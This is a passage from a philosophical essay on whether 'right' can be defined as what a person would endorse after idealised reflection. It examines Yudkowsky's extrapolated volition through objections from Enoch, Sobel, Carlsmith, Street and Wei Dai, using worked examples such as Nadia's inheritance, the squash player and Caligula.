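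In *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*, Kelley offers a similar theory and insists that its conditions contain no moral or evaluative concept. In Kelley's special sense of "ought", a person ought to do something if she would choose it after adequately considering enough facts about it that considering more wouldn't change her choice. Considering facts means picturing them, drawing inferences from them and paying attention to them. She hasn't considered them adequately if an invalid inference affected her decision, or if she would decide differently after dwelling on some fact for another hour.

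This "ought" is about what she should do all things considered. If an omnipotent being would punish extramarital sex with eternal torment, that is one of the facts she considers, and it would deter most people. To get a specifically moral "ought", Kelley suggests leaving out facts about the agent's own advantage. We can also describe this restriction without moral words, but the obvious reason for adopting it is that we already think morality isn't a matter of what we personally stand to gain.

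So it is easier to *state* the conditions without assuming what is right than to *choose* them without doing so. Wright and Boghossian thought that even stating them this way was hard, but Firth and Kelley seem to do it fairly well. To choose the conditions, though, Firth and Kelley both rely on moral opinions that they and their readers already hold.

### Watches and ice cream

We normally improve the conditions of a procedure because it tracks something independent of it. You might change your watch's battery, for example, because a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, uses this comparison against everyone who bases values on the responses of an idealised person. Someone who thinks that Mary's endorsement constitutes rightness can't say they want her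 to be well informed because that makes her more likely to endorse what is independently right.

A defender of idealising might say that it gives more believable results. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that if an act is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it, then you are already as morally discerning as you could be, and there is no point in reflecting. Enoch is willing to grant that idealised theories give better verdicts, but he replies that we could devise many theories with the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Allowing for error also doesn't settle which idealisation to use, since you could be badly wrong about rightness now even if it were whatever you would approve of after taking the murder pill.

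David Lewis suggested another reason for idealising, which is that we already try to imagine something more fully when we aren't sure whether it is valuable. Enoch accepts that we do this, but thinks the best explanation is that we believe, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent fact to find.

A philosopher could admit that our ordinary idea of value involves independent facts, and propose a revised idea that keeps the useful parts of our practice without them. Enoch makes an exception for this position and doesn't claim that his argument defeats it. The exception fits Yudkowsky quite well, because his rescue of "should" is a proposal for making the best of a confused starting point. But he can't use it and also say that "right" already means the result of extrapolation, since the exception is for people who are changing the meaning.

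In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) thinks that Enoch overlooked the best reason for idealising. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, you might have her cleanse her palate between tastes, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the same flavour doesn't always come right after she brushes her teeth. You don't need to know her favourite in advance to see the point of these precautions, and you could run the test double-blind. They help her find out how each flavour tastes to her. That is an independent fact for her to get right, but it doesn't include which flavour is best.

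Sobel extends this to a person's good in general. He imagines a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. If she still wanted to marry him when she knew exactly what it would be like, her desire would be more truly *for* the actual marriage. That is a reason to give more authority to informed desires, without assuming that anything is good apart from what people want.

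He also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. If they are right, full information would be a poor tool for reaching a conclusion picked in advance.

Enoch argues that anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should start with her actual desires, because the point of such a view is to keep her good from being alien to her. Sobel finds this too strict. When parents tell a child to try something because she might like it, they appeal to a desire she doesn't have yet, and it would be odd to call that desire alien. Enoch disagreed in a reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

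Sobel limits his argument to well-being, and his answer seems right about ice cream and marriage. It could also help with morality. A slaveholder who orders a whipping may never have pictured what it is like for the man being whipped. If she pictured it and no longer wanted the whipping, we could say that she had wanted it as she falsely imagined it.

But Yudkowsky's extrapolation also includes our becoming more the people we wished we were, and our responses to moral arguments. Suppose Mary already knows exactly how much her friends would enjoy her chocolates, and then hears an argument that everyone's pleasure matters equally. If it persuades her to share, she hasn't learned anything more about what sharing would be like, so we need a reason other than Sobel's to include that change. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has complained that both critics and defenders of idealisation fail to notice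 how many different roles it can play. Mary's two changes, in what she knows and in what she cares about, seem to illustrate his point.

### The defeated squash player

Suppose Mary's friends wonder whether she would like a surprise party. If they imagine a Mary who knows everything, she knows about the party, so it can't surprise her, and they are no longer asking about a surprise party. Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy* in 1978. We commit it when we explain a fact about the actual world by what would happen under different conditions, and those conditions would alter that fact.

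Michael Smith describes a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were perfectly rational, he would be calm and would walk over and shake hands. But as he is, he will probably hit his opponent if he gets within reach, so he should leave the court.

Smith concludes that we should take our ideal selves' advice rather than always copy what they would do. The ideal player would want the furious player to leave, even though the ideal player himself would stay to shake hands. Railton's earlier theory has the same form. He describes Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids, whatever he would choose for himself.

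The reflective account can easily adopt this. E should specify what an ideal Mary would approve of for the actual Mary, given her ignorance and her temper, rather than what the ideal Mary would do herself. For example, an ideal Mary can approve of a surprise party for the actual Mary, who doesn't know about it.

The advice also depends on the adviser's motives. We have been assuming that the squash player's ideal self wishes both players well, but he might despise his angry self and enjoy the thought of his arrest. We could require him to want what is good for them, or to want his actual self to do what is right, but then the conditions already assume what is good or right. If we instead let the extrapolation determine his motives, we have to accept whatever advice he gives.

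### Too many lives for one person

To advise Mary on how to live, her ideal self needs to know what it would be like to live each of the lives open to her. Connie Rosati doubted in a 1995 paper that one person could know all of this, because what a life is like depends partly on the character of the person living it. Prayer may feel the way it does to a nun because she has never seriously doubted her faith, and somebody who also remembers fifty happy years as an atheist can't experience prayer that way.

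Sobel, who had made a similar criticism the year before, used the example of first kisses. Mary could have had her first kiss with any one of many people. Her ideal self is supposed to know what each of these first kisses would have been like, but once she has experienced one, she is no longer someone who has never been kissed.

We might erase Mary's memory between kisses and restore all her memories at the end. She would then have to compare them, and how she did so would depend on her character. A cautious woman and an adventurous one could remember the same lives equally well and rank them differently. If Mary was cautious in some of those lives and adventurous in others, someone has to decide which character she should have when she ranks them.

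Sobel recognises that this weakens his reply to Enoch. He defended idealising on the ground that it gives people an accurate forecast of their options, and he says an idealisation loses this support to the extent that it can't provide one. But theories can require less. Bernard Williams required only that people be free of false beliefs, such as the belief that a glass of petrol is gin, and Lewis required accurate powers of imagination. Many moral questions also require much less experience than choosing a whole life does. For example, Mary can learn what a whipping is like without having lived as a nun.

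### Starting from the values one has

We could avoid many of these problems by improving Mary's knowledge and leaving her values alone, but Carlsmith explains why this is hard to do. If a paperclip machine's goal were written in a particular part of its program, we could make the machine cleverer and then check that the goal was still the same. But then we wouldn't need to idealise the machine to find out what it valued, because we could read the goal in the program. People have a jumble of desires, habits and principles, and the extrapolation was supposed to show what values these add up to.

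Even full information, which still looks like the most neutral condition, wouldn't settle how much weight Mary should give an elegant principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. A mind that knew everything might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. "I guess you could say it's kind of like happiness," this being tells him, though the patterns probably aren't conscious, and the actual Carlsmith would feel safer with a field of happy puppies.

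Mary's present attitudes may not be enough to settle how to idealise her, because attitudes can conflict. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't want this. Yudkowsky's procedure would probably discount her malice, since she hopes to be rid of it. But the hope and the malice are both her desires, and it isn't obvious why the hope should take priority just because it is about another desire. We could say that her ideal self would side with the hope, but that depends on how we idealised her, which brings us back to C = f(C).

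We could ask for ten copies of Harriet to think about it for a thousand years. Carlsmith always wants to ask why not a hundred copies, or a second team to check the first. Any stopping point seems arbitrary if the process is supposed to make something valuable, but if the process is only a way of finding something out, we can stop once we are confident enough.

He concludes that no hypothetical self can settle what we should value unless we choose to let it. We can still be wrong about how to get what we already care about, and we can decide to defer to a wiser version of ourselves on some questions.

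Others would do without the ideal self. *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* (Reitsma, 2026) criticises a 2024 book by Marko Jurjako, who uses a process of idealisation to determine what reasons each of us has. Reitsma thinks a simpler theory based on our desires can answer the question that led Jurjako to idealise. A tired parent has a reason to go to bed because she is sleepy, and a stronger reason to tuck in her child first because she loves him. We don't seem to need an idealised version of her to explain this. But if reasons depend only on what people already care about, Ord's Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure, has no reason to share her chocolates. Yudkowsky can't accept such a theory of rightness, because he wants the slaveholder to be mistaken even if nothing she cares about now implies that she is.

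He therefore has to choose conditions, and he has to use moral judgement to do it. This isn't a vicious circle in itself. Mary can be sure that the murder pill is not an argument and have no idea whether it is wrong to eat meat, so she can use the first judgement to work out the second. People likewise had to start with a crude standard of temperature, how hot things felt, and used it to find a better one. They accepted the first thermometers because the liquid rose when things felt hotter, and later trusted the thermometer over their own skin, for example when tepid water felt warm to a hand that had been in the snow.

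If reflection tracks rightness, Mary is in a similar position, although she has no check as convenient as boiling water. If reflection constitutes rightness, her position is more like the club's. The founders can't show that the two-thirds rule was correct under the club's rules, because the club had no rules until they adopted it. The later rules bind the members because they accepted the first one. Similarly, any authority Mary's extrapolated values have for her must come from the values she starts with, including her views about what counts as a good argument. Her extrapolated values can correct many of her opinions, but they can't give her a reason to start from the values she did.

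That answer works only if the starting conditions are Mary's own. Yudkowsky would overrule the fundamentalist who values never changing her mind, which may be wise for someone designing an AI. But if she chose the conditions herself, reflection might leave her views unchanged, and her present opinions about what is right would then all be correct in her sense of the word. Someone who thinks she could still be wrong is judging her by a standard she doesn't accept, and can't derive that standard by extrapolating her views on her own terms.

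## What is right if reflection diverges or ends in values we abhor?

Even if Mary and her critics agreed on which changes of mind count as reflection, her final values could still depend on how her reflection happened to go. Yudkowsky allowed for this in the comments under *Morality as Fixed Computation*, saying that hearing the same things in different orders might send us into "distinct attractors". An attractor is a state that a process settles into. If you release a marble on a ridge between two valleys, a tiny push can determine which valley it settles in.

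### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose Nadia has to decide how to spend an inheritance, and she will hear two arguments. One is that a stranger's pain is just as bad as her sister's, and the other is that loving people means putting them first. Her conclusion depends on which argument she hears first, even though she makes no factual mistake in either case. If she hears about the stranger's pain first, the appeal to love strikes her as an excuse for selfishness, and she ends up giving family and strangers equal weight. If she hears about love first, the argument about strangers sounds to her like something only a person without a family would say, and she ends up giving weight only to her family.

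Nadia has three options, which would benefit her family and strangers by these amounts:

| Option | Family | Strangers | Score if she weighs both equally | Score if she weighs family alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| C | 11 | 3 | 14 | 11 |

After reflecting in one order she prefers B to A, by 13 to 10, and after reflecting in the other she prefers A to B, by 10 to 4. But she puts C first in both cases, with a score of 14 in the first and 11 in the second. So if C is available, we can say what she would endorse on reflection without deciding which order was correct.

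Yudkowsky hoped an AI would find this kind of agreement when it searched all the orders of argument. He would have treated the "coherence or incoherence" of the results as the person's extrapolated volition. Twenty arguments can be ordered in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ ways, so the AI would presumably need a shortcut.

He raised the problem only for AI. Between humans, he said, we don't worry much about the order of valid arguments, and anyone who tells you a true fact that affects your morality is helping you. That is reasonable for a conversation, but if "right" *means* what Nadia would endorse on reflection, the order matters even if nobody builds an AI, because without some way of dealing with it there is no single answer to what she would endorse.

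The agreement on C also depends on which orders of argument we include. Let *w* be the weight Nadia gives to strangers, with her family's weight fixed at 1. B then scores 4 + 9*w* and C scores 11 + 3*w*, so she prefers B to C only if *w* is more than 7/6. Suppose a third order left her so ashamed of her comfortable life that she gave strangers twice the weight of her family. B would score 22 and C would score 17. The three orders would then agree that C is better than A, but not that C is best.

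If C isn't available, someone has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose 600 of 1,000 possible orders lead Nadia to weigh everyone equally, and the other 400 lead her to weigh her family alone. If we count each order as one vote, B beats A by 600 to 400. If we average the scores instead, A gets 10 and B gets 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 4 = 9.4, so A wins. Yudkowsky didn't say in this exchange how to choose between voting and averaging. He might refuse to do either and report that Nadia's volition is incoherent about A and B, but then we still don't know which is right.

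### Approving of every step

Toby Ord's chain of approved changes shows how even a single course of reflection can leave us unsure which of Nadia's views counts. Suppose Nadia begins by caring only about her family, so that *w* = 0, and reflection raises *w* to ¼, then ½, then ¾, then 1. At each stage she approves of any version of herself whose weight is within ¼ of her current one. She therefore approves of each change when it happens, although at the start she would be appalled by the person she eventually becomes.

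| Stage | Weight for strangers | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | ¼ | 10 | 6.25 |
| 3 | ½ | 10 | 8.5 |
| 4 | ¾ | 10 | 10.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 13 |

If what is right depends on the last stage of her reflection, she should choose B. If she may go only as far as her first self would approve, she stops at a weight of ¼ and should choose A. But the second rule's answer depends on when she applies it. Once she reaches ¼, she can apply it again and go on to ½, and so on to the end.

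Yudkowsky called such a chain progress, and it would be absurd to let the ancient Greeks veto the abolition of slavery. But Nadia's approval of each step can't be what makes the chain count as progress. By the same rule, a woman who started at 1 would approve of moving to ¾, then ½, and eventually to caring only about her family. Anyone who calls one of these chains progress and the other decline is using some standard besides approval at each step.

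The Nadia with two attractors can go either way on reflection, depending on what she hears first. So a defender can't answer her case by insisting that the better arguments would all take her in one direction, though that may be true of many people.

### Would "right" stand for nothing?

Wei Dai thought this sort of divergence was enough to refute Yudkowsky's theory. A typical person's morality might turn out to be incoherent when extrapolated. He argued that "right" would then designate nothing under the theory, even though the word should still mean something. His objection applies even if people don't disagree, because one person's reflection could fail to cohere. Reflection might also never end. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked in 2008 what would happen if a person had several attractors, or none, and suggested that her mood on hearing an argument, or a recent cup of coffee, could determine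 the outcome.

Wei Dai's practical reason for his view was that if "right" refers to nothing and we build an AI to do what is right, it will do nothing. His philosophical reason was that when he says "It's right for me to save that child", he thinks he must be saying something meaningful.

Another participant replied that a believer can sincerely say that God has commanded her to save a child, and her sincerity is no evidence that God exists. This is a fair reply. A sentence can also be meaningful when a word in it refers to nothing, as "Vulcan orbits inside Mercury" was when astronomers mistakenly believed in a planet called Vulcan. But Wei Dai would still have to accept that nobody ever says anything true by calling an act right, which is a serious problem for a theory that was supposed to save morality from despair.

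We can avoid that result if the incoherence is only partial. There may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but a man with no hair is certainly bald. Similarly, we could say that an act is right if Nadia would endorse it wherever her reflection could end, wrong if she would reject it wherever her reflection could end, and otherwise neither. This fits Yudkowsky's wording in 2008, when he spoke of the morality he would have after hearing all the arguments "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

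This also helps settle what the AI should do. Suppose Nadia can choose A, B or nothing, and doing nothing benefits nobody. She is divided between A and B, but in both orders she ranks doing nothing last, with a score of 0. An AI that did nothing because she was divided would be choosing the one option she would certainly reject. In a different case, stopping might be sensible. A contributor arguing with Wei Dai pointed out that if an AI meant to carry out our extrapolated volition shuts down, we can still go on thinking for ourselves.

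Constructivists, who base a person's reasons on what follows from her own values, face a similar difficulty. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes somebody in a café who judges both that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. On Sharon Street's account, nobody can genuinely make two judgements that conflict this directly, so neither gives her a reason. She then seems to have no reason to choose either dish, though both are nice, filling and cheap.

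Street can settle some conflicts by asking which judgement the person holds more deeply. Someone with a nut allergy may think she should eat a bowl of chili that turns out to contain nuts, but her wish for a long life supports far more of her other judgements, so it takes priority. This doesn't help in the café, where both judgements are held equally weakly, or if reflection could lead Nadia to either of two equally deep convictions.

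Street can also argue from what a goal requires. If you ought to have lunch and the café serves only soup and salad, you can't have lunch without having one of them. The paper accepts that Street can derive a reason to have *one or the other*, but she can't easily derive a reason to have the soup. For that she would need the principle that you have some reason to do anything that would be enough to achieve your goal, which would give a hungry person a reason to kill herself, since that would end her hunger. Nadia is in much the same position. She has a reason to choose A or B over doing nothing, but her reflection gives her no reason to choose A in particular.

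Partial indeterminacy is easy to accept about lunch, and not very hard to accept about A and B. But it would be intolerable if one order in a thousand led Nadia to defend slavery, because slavery would then be neither right nor wrong in her sense of the word. We could require agreement across nearly every order instead of every order, but somebody would then also have to choose how many orders are enough.

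How much this matters depends partly on what people want from morality. In *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, Barros (2019) suspects that we care more about having a definite answer to what we ought to do than about everyone having the same answer, though he says the evidence he considers doesn't settle it. If he is right, a theory that gives Nadia no answer has a more serious problem than one that gives her and her neighbour different answers.

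Wei Dai suggested that, whatever "right" turns out to mean, doing what is right should be at least as good as acting on his current preferences. Doing nothing fails this minimum standard. We could therefore fall back on Nadia's present values whenever her reflection fails to cohere. If she now gives strangers half the weight of her family, A scores 10 and B scores 8.5, so she should choose A. But we would then be using her present opinion to decide the questions on which further thought would unsettle it.

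Alternatively, "right" may stand for a function that reflection doesn't always lead us to. Perhaps everyone's benefit counts equally, and Nadia is mistaken if she ends up caring only about her family, even though no argument would now change her mind. There would then be a definite answer about A and B. We would still have to explain why her word stands for this function and not another that fits her past judgements equally well, which was the difficulty Chappell raised. R would also differ from E, because R would have one answer where her reflection can lead to two.

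Another contributor to the discussion with Wei Dai said that we want to improve a mind in the *right* way, not in a coherent or balanced way, and that coherence is only a rough guide to whether we have done so. If incoherence is a sign of a particular error, we can correct that error, and if it isn't, he saw nothing wrong with it. Wei Dai replied that this was a different theory from Yudkowsky's, which needs a fixed definition of extrapolation and of coherence. That seems correct, because if "right" is the standard for judging how to extrapolate, it can't also be whatever the extrapolation produces.

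### Learning that you would approve of torture

Nadia's reflection might instead be coherent but lead her to values we abhor. Suppose a machine that has always been reliable predicts that she would end up approving of torturing people for fun, whatever order she heard the arguments in. If "right" means what she would endorse on reflection, she should conclude from this prediction that torturing people for fun is right.

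Few people would conclude that torture for fun is right. Suppose Nadia was 99.9% sure that it is wrong, and 90% sure that this procedure reveals what is right. The machine's report shows that these beliefs can't both be true. If they were independent before the report, the chance that only the belief about torture was true was 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999. The chance that only the belief about the procedure was true was 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, and the chance that both were false was 0.0001. These add up to 0.1009, so her confidence in the procedure should fall from 90% to 0.0009 ÷ 0.1009, or just under 1%.

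A slaveholder who was 99.9% sure that slavery was permissible could do the same calculation on learning that reflection would make her an abolitionist. Two readers argued about this in the comments under *Morality as Fixed Computation*. One asked what an AI should do if someone reprogrammed all of us to like murder, both as murderers and as victims. When the other refused to take the moral arguments of "murder-lovers" seriously, the first asked whether he would have refused on the same grounds to listen to arguments against slavery if he had been born in 1800. The second reader agreed that we shouldn't lightly write people off for disagreeing with us, but said that if he knew anything at all about morality, he knew that murder was wrong.

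Both readers have a point, and we can't tell from the strength of our convictions which cases are like murder and which are like slavery. It would help if Nadia could follow the reasons for the change. Abolitionists could point to suffering and fear, which slaveholders already cared about in their own families. If the machine could explain the case for torture only by first turning her into someone who found it convincing, she should be much more suspicious.

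Giving Nadia's present self a veto could protect her from values she now abhors, but a veto strong enough to stop every abhorrent ending would also stop much of what Yudkowsky wants to call progress. Under this rule, she endorses something on reflection only if it wouldn't horrify her now. If she starts out caring only for her family, she could then veto caring about everyone, and the Greeks could veto our values.

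Yudkowsky could say that Nadia has nothing to fear in practice, because her horror of cruelty is among her deepest values and hardly any process that counts as reflection would remove it. The same is probably true of most people. But this doesn't show that "right" and the result of extrapolation are identical by meaning. When Nadia takes the machine's report as evidence against the procedure, she allows that she could reflect perfectly and still reach the wrong answer. If "right" simply meant the result of extrapolation, that possibility would be a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor.

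A defender can answer that Nadia is confused about her own word, and that if she fully understood it, she would see that she had either misjudged torture or misdescribed reflection. We can't rule this out, since people sometimes misunderstand their own concepts. But the defender needs evidence for it, and Nadia's considered reaction to the case is evidence against it.

Nadia worries that her actual mind might already lead to torture, so holding that mind fixed, as Yudkowsky does with the murder pill, doesn't help here.

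### Caligula

Somebody else's reflection could also end in values we abhor. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who knows all the facts, has ideally coherent values, and judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. In the usual version of the case, his only aim is to make others suffer, so he has no other values for anyone to appeal to. The real Roman emperor presumably also wanted admiration and a long life, and someone might have talked him out of some of his cruelty by appealing to those.

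Constructivism seems to imply that someone who still values torture after reflection has reason to torture people. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* treats this as half of a familiar complaint that constructivists allow both too many reasons and too few. The other half is that a person who sees no reason to save a drowning child may have no reason to do so, even if she would sacrifice nothing.

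Some constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, try to show that Caligula is incoherent because anyone who values anything is committed to valuing other people's humanity. Walden describes one possible ground for what we ought to do as practical reason as such, a faculty that is the same in everyone. If Korsgaard could derive concern for others from that faculty alone, no coherent mind could lack that concern. Barros finds her argument unsupported, and it is hard to see which of Caligula's beliefs contradict each other.

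Street accepts that there could be a coherent Caligula and that he would be making no mistake about his reasons. To make this easier to believe, she distinguishes *moral* reasons from what someone has reason to do overall. We can still call it immoral for him to torture people, and we have excellent reasons of our own to lock him up. She denies only that he has reasons to stop that are independent of what he values.

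Street thinks Caligula's reasons depend on Caligula's values, whoever is discussing them, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the meaning of "right" depends on the *speaker's* mind. So when Nadia says that Caligula shouldn't torture anyone, Yudkowsky's view implies that whether her claim is true doesn't depend on what Caligula would think after reflection.

This is why an abhorrent end to Nadia's own reflection has such different consequences from an abhorrent end to Caligula's. If Yudkowsky is right, she can learn nothing from Caligula's reflection about what is right in her sense of the word, but she is supposed to be able to learn everything about it from her own. Caligula does give her one reason to worry about herself, because his values are perfectly coherent. Learning that she would reach the same values whatever order she heard the arguments in is therefore not enough to reassure her about what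 those values would be.

Many people will still want to say that Caligula is wrong in a sense that he and Nadia share. Barros thinks relativists can allow this by accepting a view about language called *non-indexical contextualism*. If Nadia says "I am hungry" and Caligula says "I am not hungry", they make claims about different people and don't contradict each other. But on one view of time, somebody who says "Socrates is sitting" in the morning and somebody who says it at night make the same claim, which can be true in the morning and false at night. Moral claims could work like that, with people's standards taking the place of times. Nadia would then say that the torture is wrong, Caligula would deny exactly what she says, and each would be correct by the standard that applies to the speaker.

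That preserves the contradiction between them, unlike Yudkowsky's account of two different functions. It doesn't make Caligula mistaken, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks he is.

### Would human beings agree?

Yudkowsky can treat Caligula much as he treats the paperclip machine, but he was more hopeful about ordinary humans. In 2008 he wrote that there is "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" between neurologically intact people, mainly because of what he called the psychological unity of humankind.

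The argument for that unity comes from sexual reproduction. If a complicated piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, each inherited independently and carried by half the population, only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) will have all ten. Natural selection can't do much to improve machinery that nearly everyone lacks, so complicated adaptations have to spread to almost the whole species. If moral thinking relies on machinery like this, almost everyone should have it.

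This is a good argument that people share the capacities for sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness, but it gives much less reason to think that these are equally strong in everyone. Two people could have the same capacities but give strangers weights of 0.5 and 0.8. That difference alone would lead the first to prefer A, by 10 to 8.5, and the second to prefer B, by 11.2 to 10. Nadia's example also shows that similar brains can't guarantee that different people will reach the same conclusion, because she could reach either of two conclusions with the same brain.

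One reader complained some years later that Yudkowsky had argued only that something *like* moral realism is possible in a world made of physics. To show that it is true of us, he would have to show that people's values would converge strongly as they learned more and removed contradictions from their thinking, and the reader found no argument that they would. This complaint seems a little harsh, since the argument from shared psychology is an argument for some convergence, but that argument is far too weak to establish strong convergence.

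One writer suggested that if we gave our wealth and knowledge to a culture that practised torture and human sacrifice, its morality would gradually become more like ours, but ours would not become more like theirs. He said this was an empirical question, and there is some historical evidence for his view, since many societies have given up slavery and human sacrifice. But these societies traded with, conquered and imitated each other, so they are not independent tests. Wealth and foreign pressure may also explain changes we would like to credit to reflection.

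Another reader asked about psychopaths, who he said make up about 1% of the population. Yudkowsky limits his hope to neurologically intact people, but there is some evidence that psychopathy is a strategy maintained by natural selection rather than a defect. Someone else added that plenty of people with normal brains want revenge for its own sake or care intensely about purity. Yudkowsky wondered whether we could persuade a psychopath to take a pill that made him more like the rest of us, and whether we would be justified in forcing him to take it. If the psychopath's values change only because of the pill, then on Yudkowsky's own account of the murder pill, the psychopath has started asking a different question rather than discovered the answer to his old one.

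We expect all sufficiently intelligent minds to agree about physics, even though no argument will persuade a rock, but the same may not hold for values. One participant explained the difference by saying that two sides who disagree about physics can always go to war, and the side with the better theory will tend to win, since bombs built on bad physics don't explode. A mind with the wrong ultimate values seems to face no similar disadvantage, so long as it is right about everything else.

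Even if people never converged, R and E could still coincide for each person, since each person's "right" could stand for a different function. Convergence would help anyone who wanted an AI to act on everyone's volition, but it wouldn't prove that people had reached the truth, since they could all share a bias that reflection never removes.

### Telling someone to stop

If people's values don't converge, we may wonder what standing anyone has to condemn anyone else. Carlsmith takes up this problem in an essay on subjectivism, his term for views on which what you should do depends, in the end, on your own idealised values. He uses the term broadly enough to cover Yudkowsky's view. He imagines you and a paperclip machine arriving at an empty planet. You would turn it into a utopia, the machine would turn it into paperclips, and neither of you will share or bargain. You fight, and no standard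 independent of your values and the machine's favours either of you.

This stops seeming tolerable when Carlsmith describes a group of bored men who find a homeless man in an alley and beat him for fun. He imagines coming across them and saying "Stop". He doesn't think he would just be expressing a preference or trying to frighten them. Nor would he be telling them that they would regret this if they understood it better, even if that were true. He draws on Hobbes's distinction between *counsel* and *command*, which he recalls from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If somebody is standing on your foot, you can advise him that moving would make the world better by his own standards, or you can tell him to get off.

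What people would endorse on reflection seems to give us grounds only for advising them. A subjectivist once told Carlsmith that the Nazis were wrong because they would not have endorsed what they did if they had been better informed and thought everything through. Carlsmith doubts that our condemnation depends on this. And showing that people are mistaken by their own standards doesn't usually entitle us to command them. If Bob refuses chemotherapy that he would want if he thought clearly, he is making a terrible mistake, but he is entitled to make it.

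Yudkowsky can say that the beating is wrong without predicting what the men would think after reflection, as he can with Caligula. But that doesn't explain why his judgement should bind the men if their own function differs from his.

Carlsmith points out that an objective standard wouldn't be enough to explain this either. Suppose the universe somehow contained the one true set of values, and according to it everyone should maximise pleasure. You could correctly tell the men that they were failing to maximise pleasure, but you would still only be giving them information. So reflective endorsement isn't the only account that lacks authority, and someone who gives it up for this reason may not find that authority in a more objective account.

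Carlsmith tentatively suggests that some authority comes from norms that agents with very different values all have reason to uphold, because such norms let them pursue their aims without destroying each other. When you tell the men to stop, you speak for those norms as well as for yourself and the victim. You also treat the men as members of a community who can answer for what they do, unlike a tiger or an avalanche.

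This works best among people who have something to fear from one another. The homeless man can do little to help or harm the men in the alley, so they may gain little from a rule that protects him. They would have more reason to accept the rule if they had to choose it without knowing whether they would be the attackers or the victim, but someone who knows he is strong can refuse to think about it that way, and a coherent Caligula with a loyal army probably would. Carlsmith admits that his suggestion doesn't capture his feeling that the beating is simply wrong, as if God were roaring in anger.
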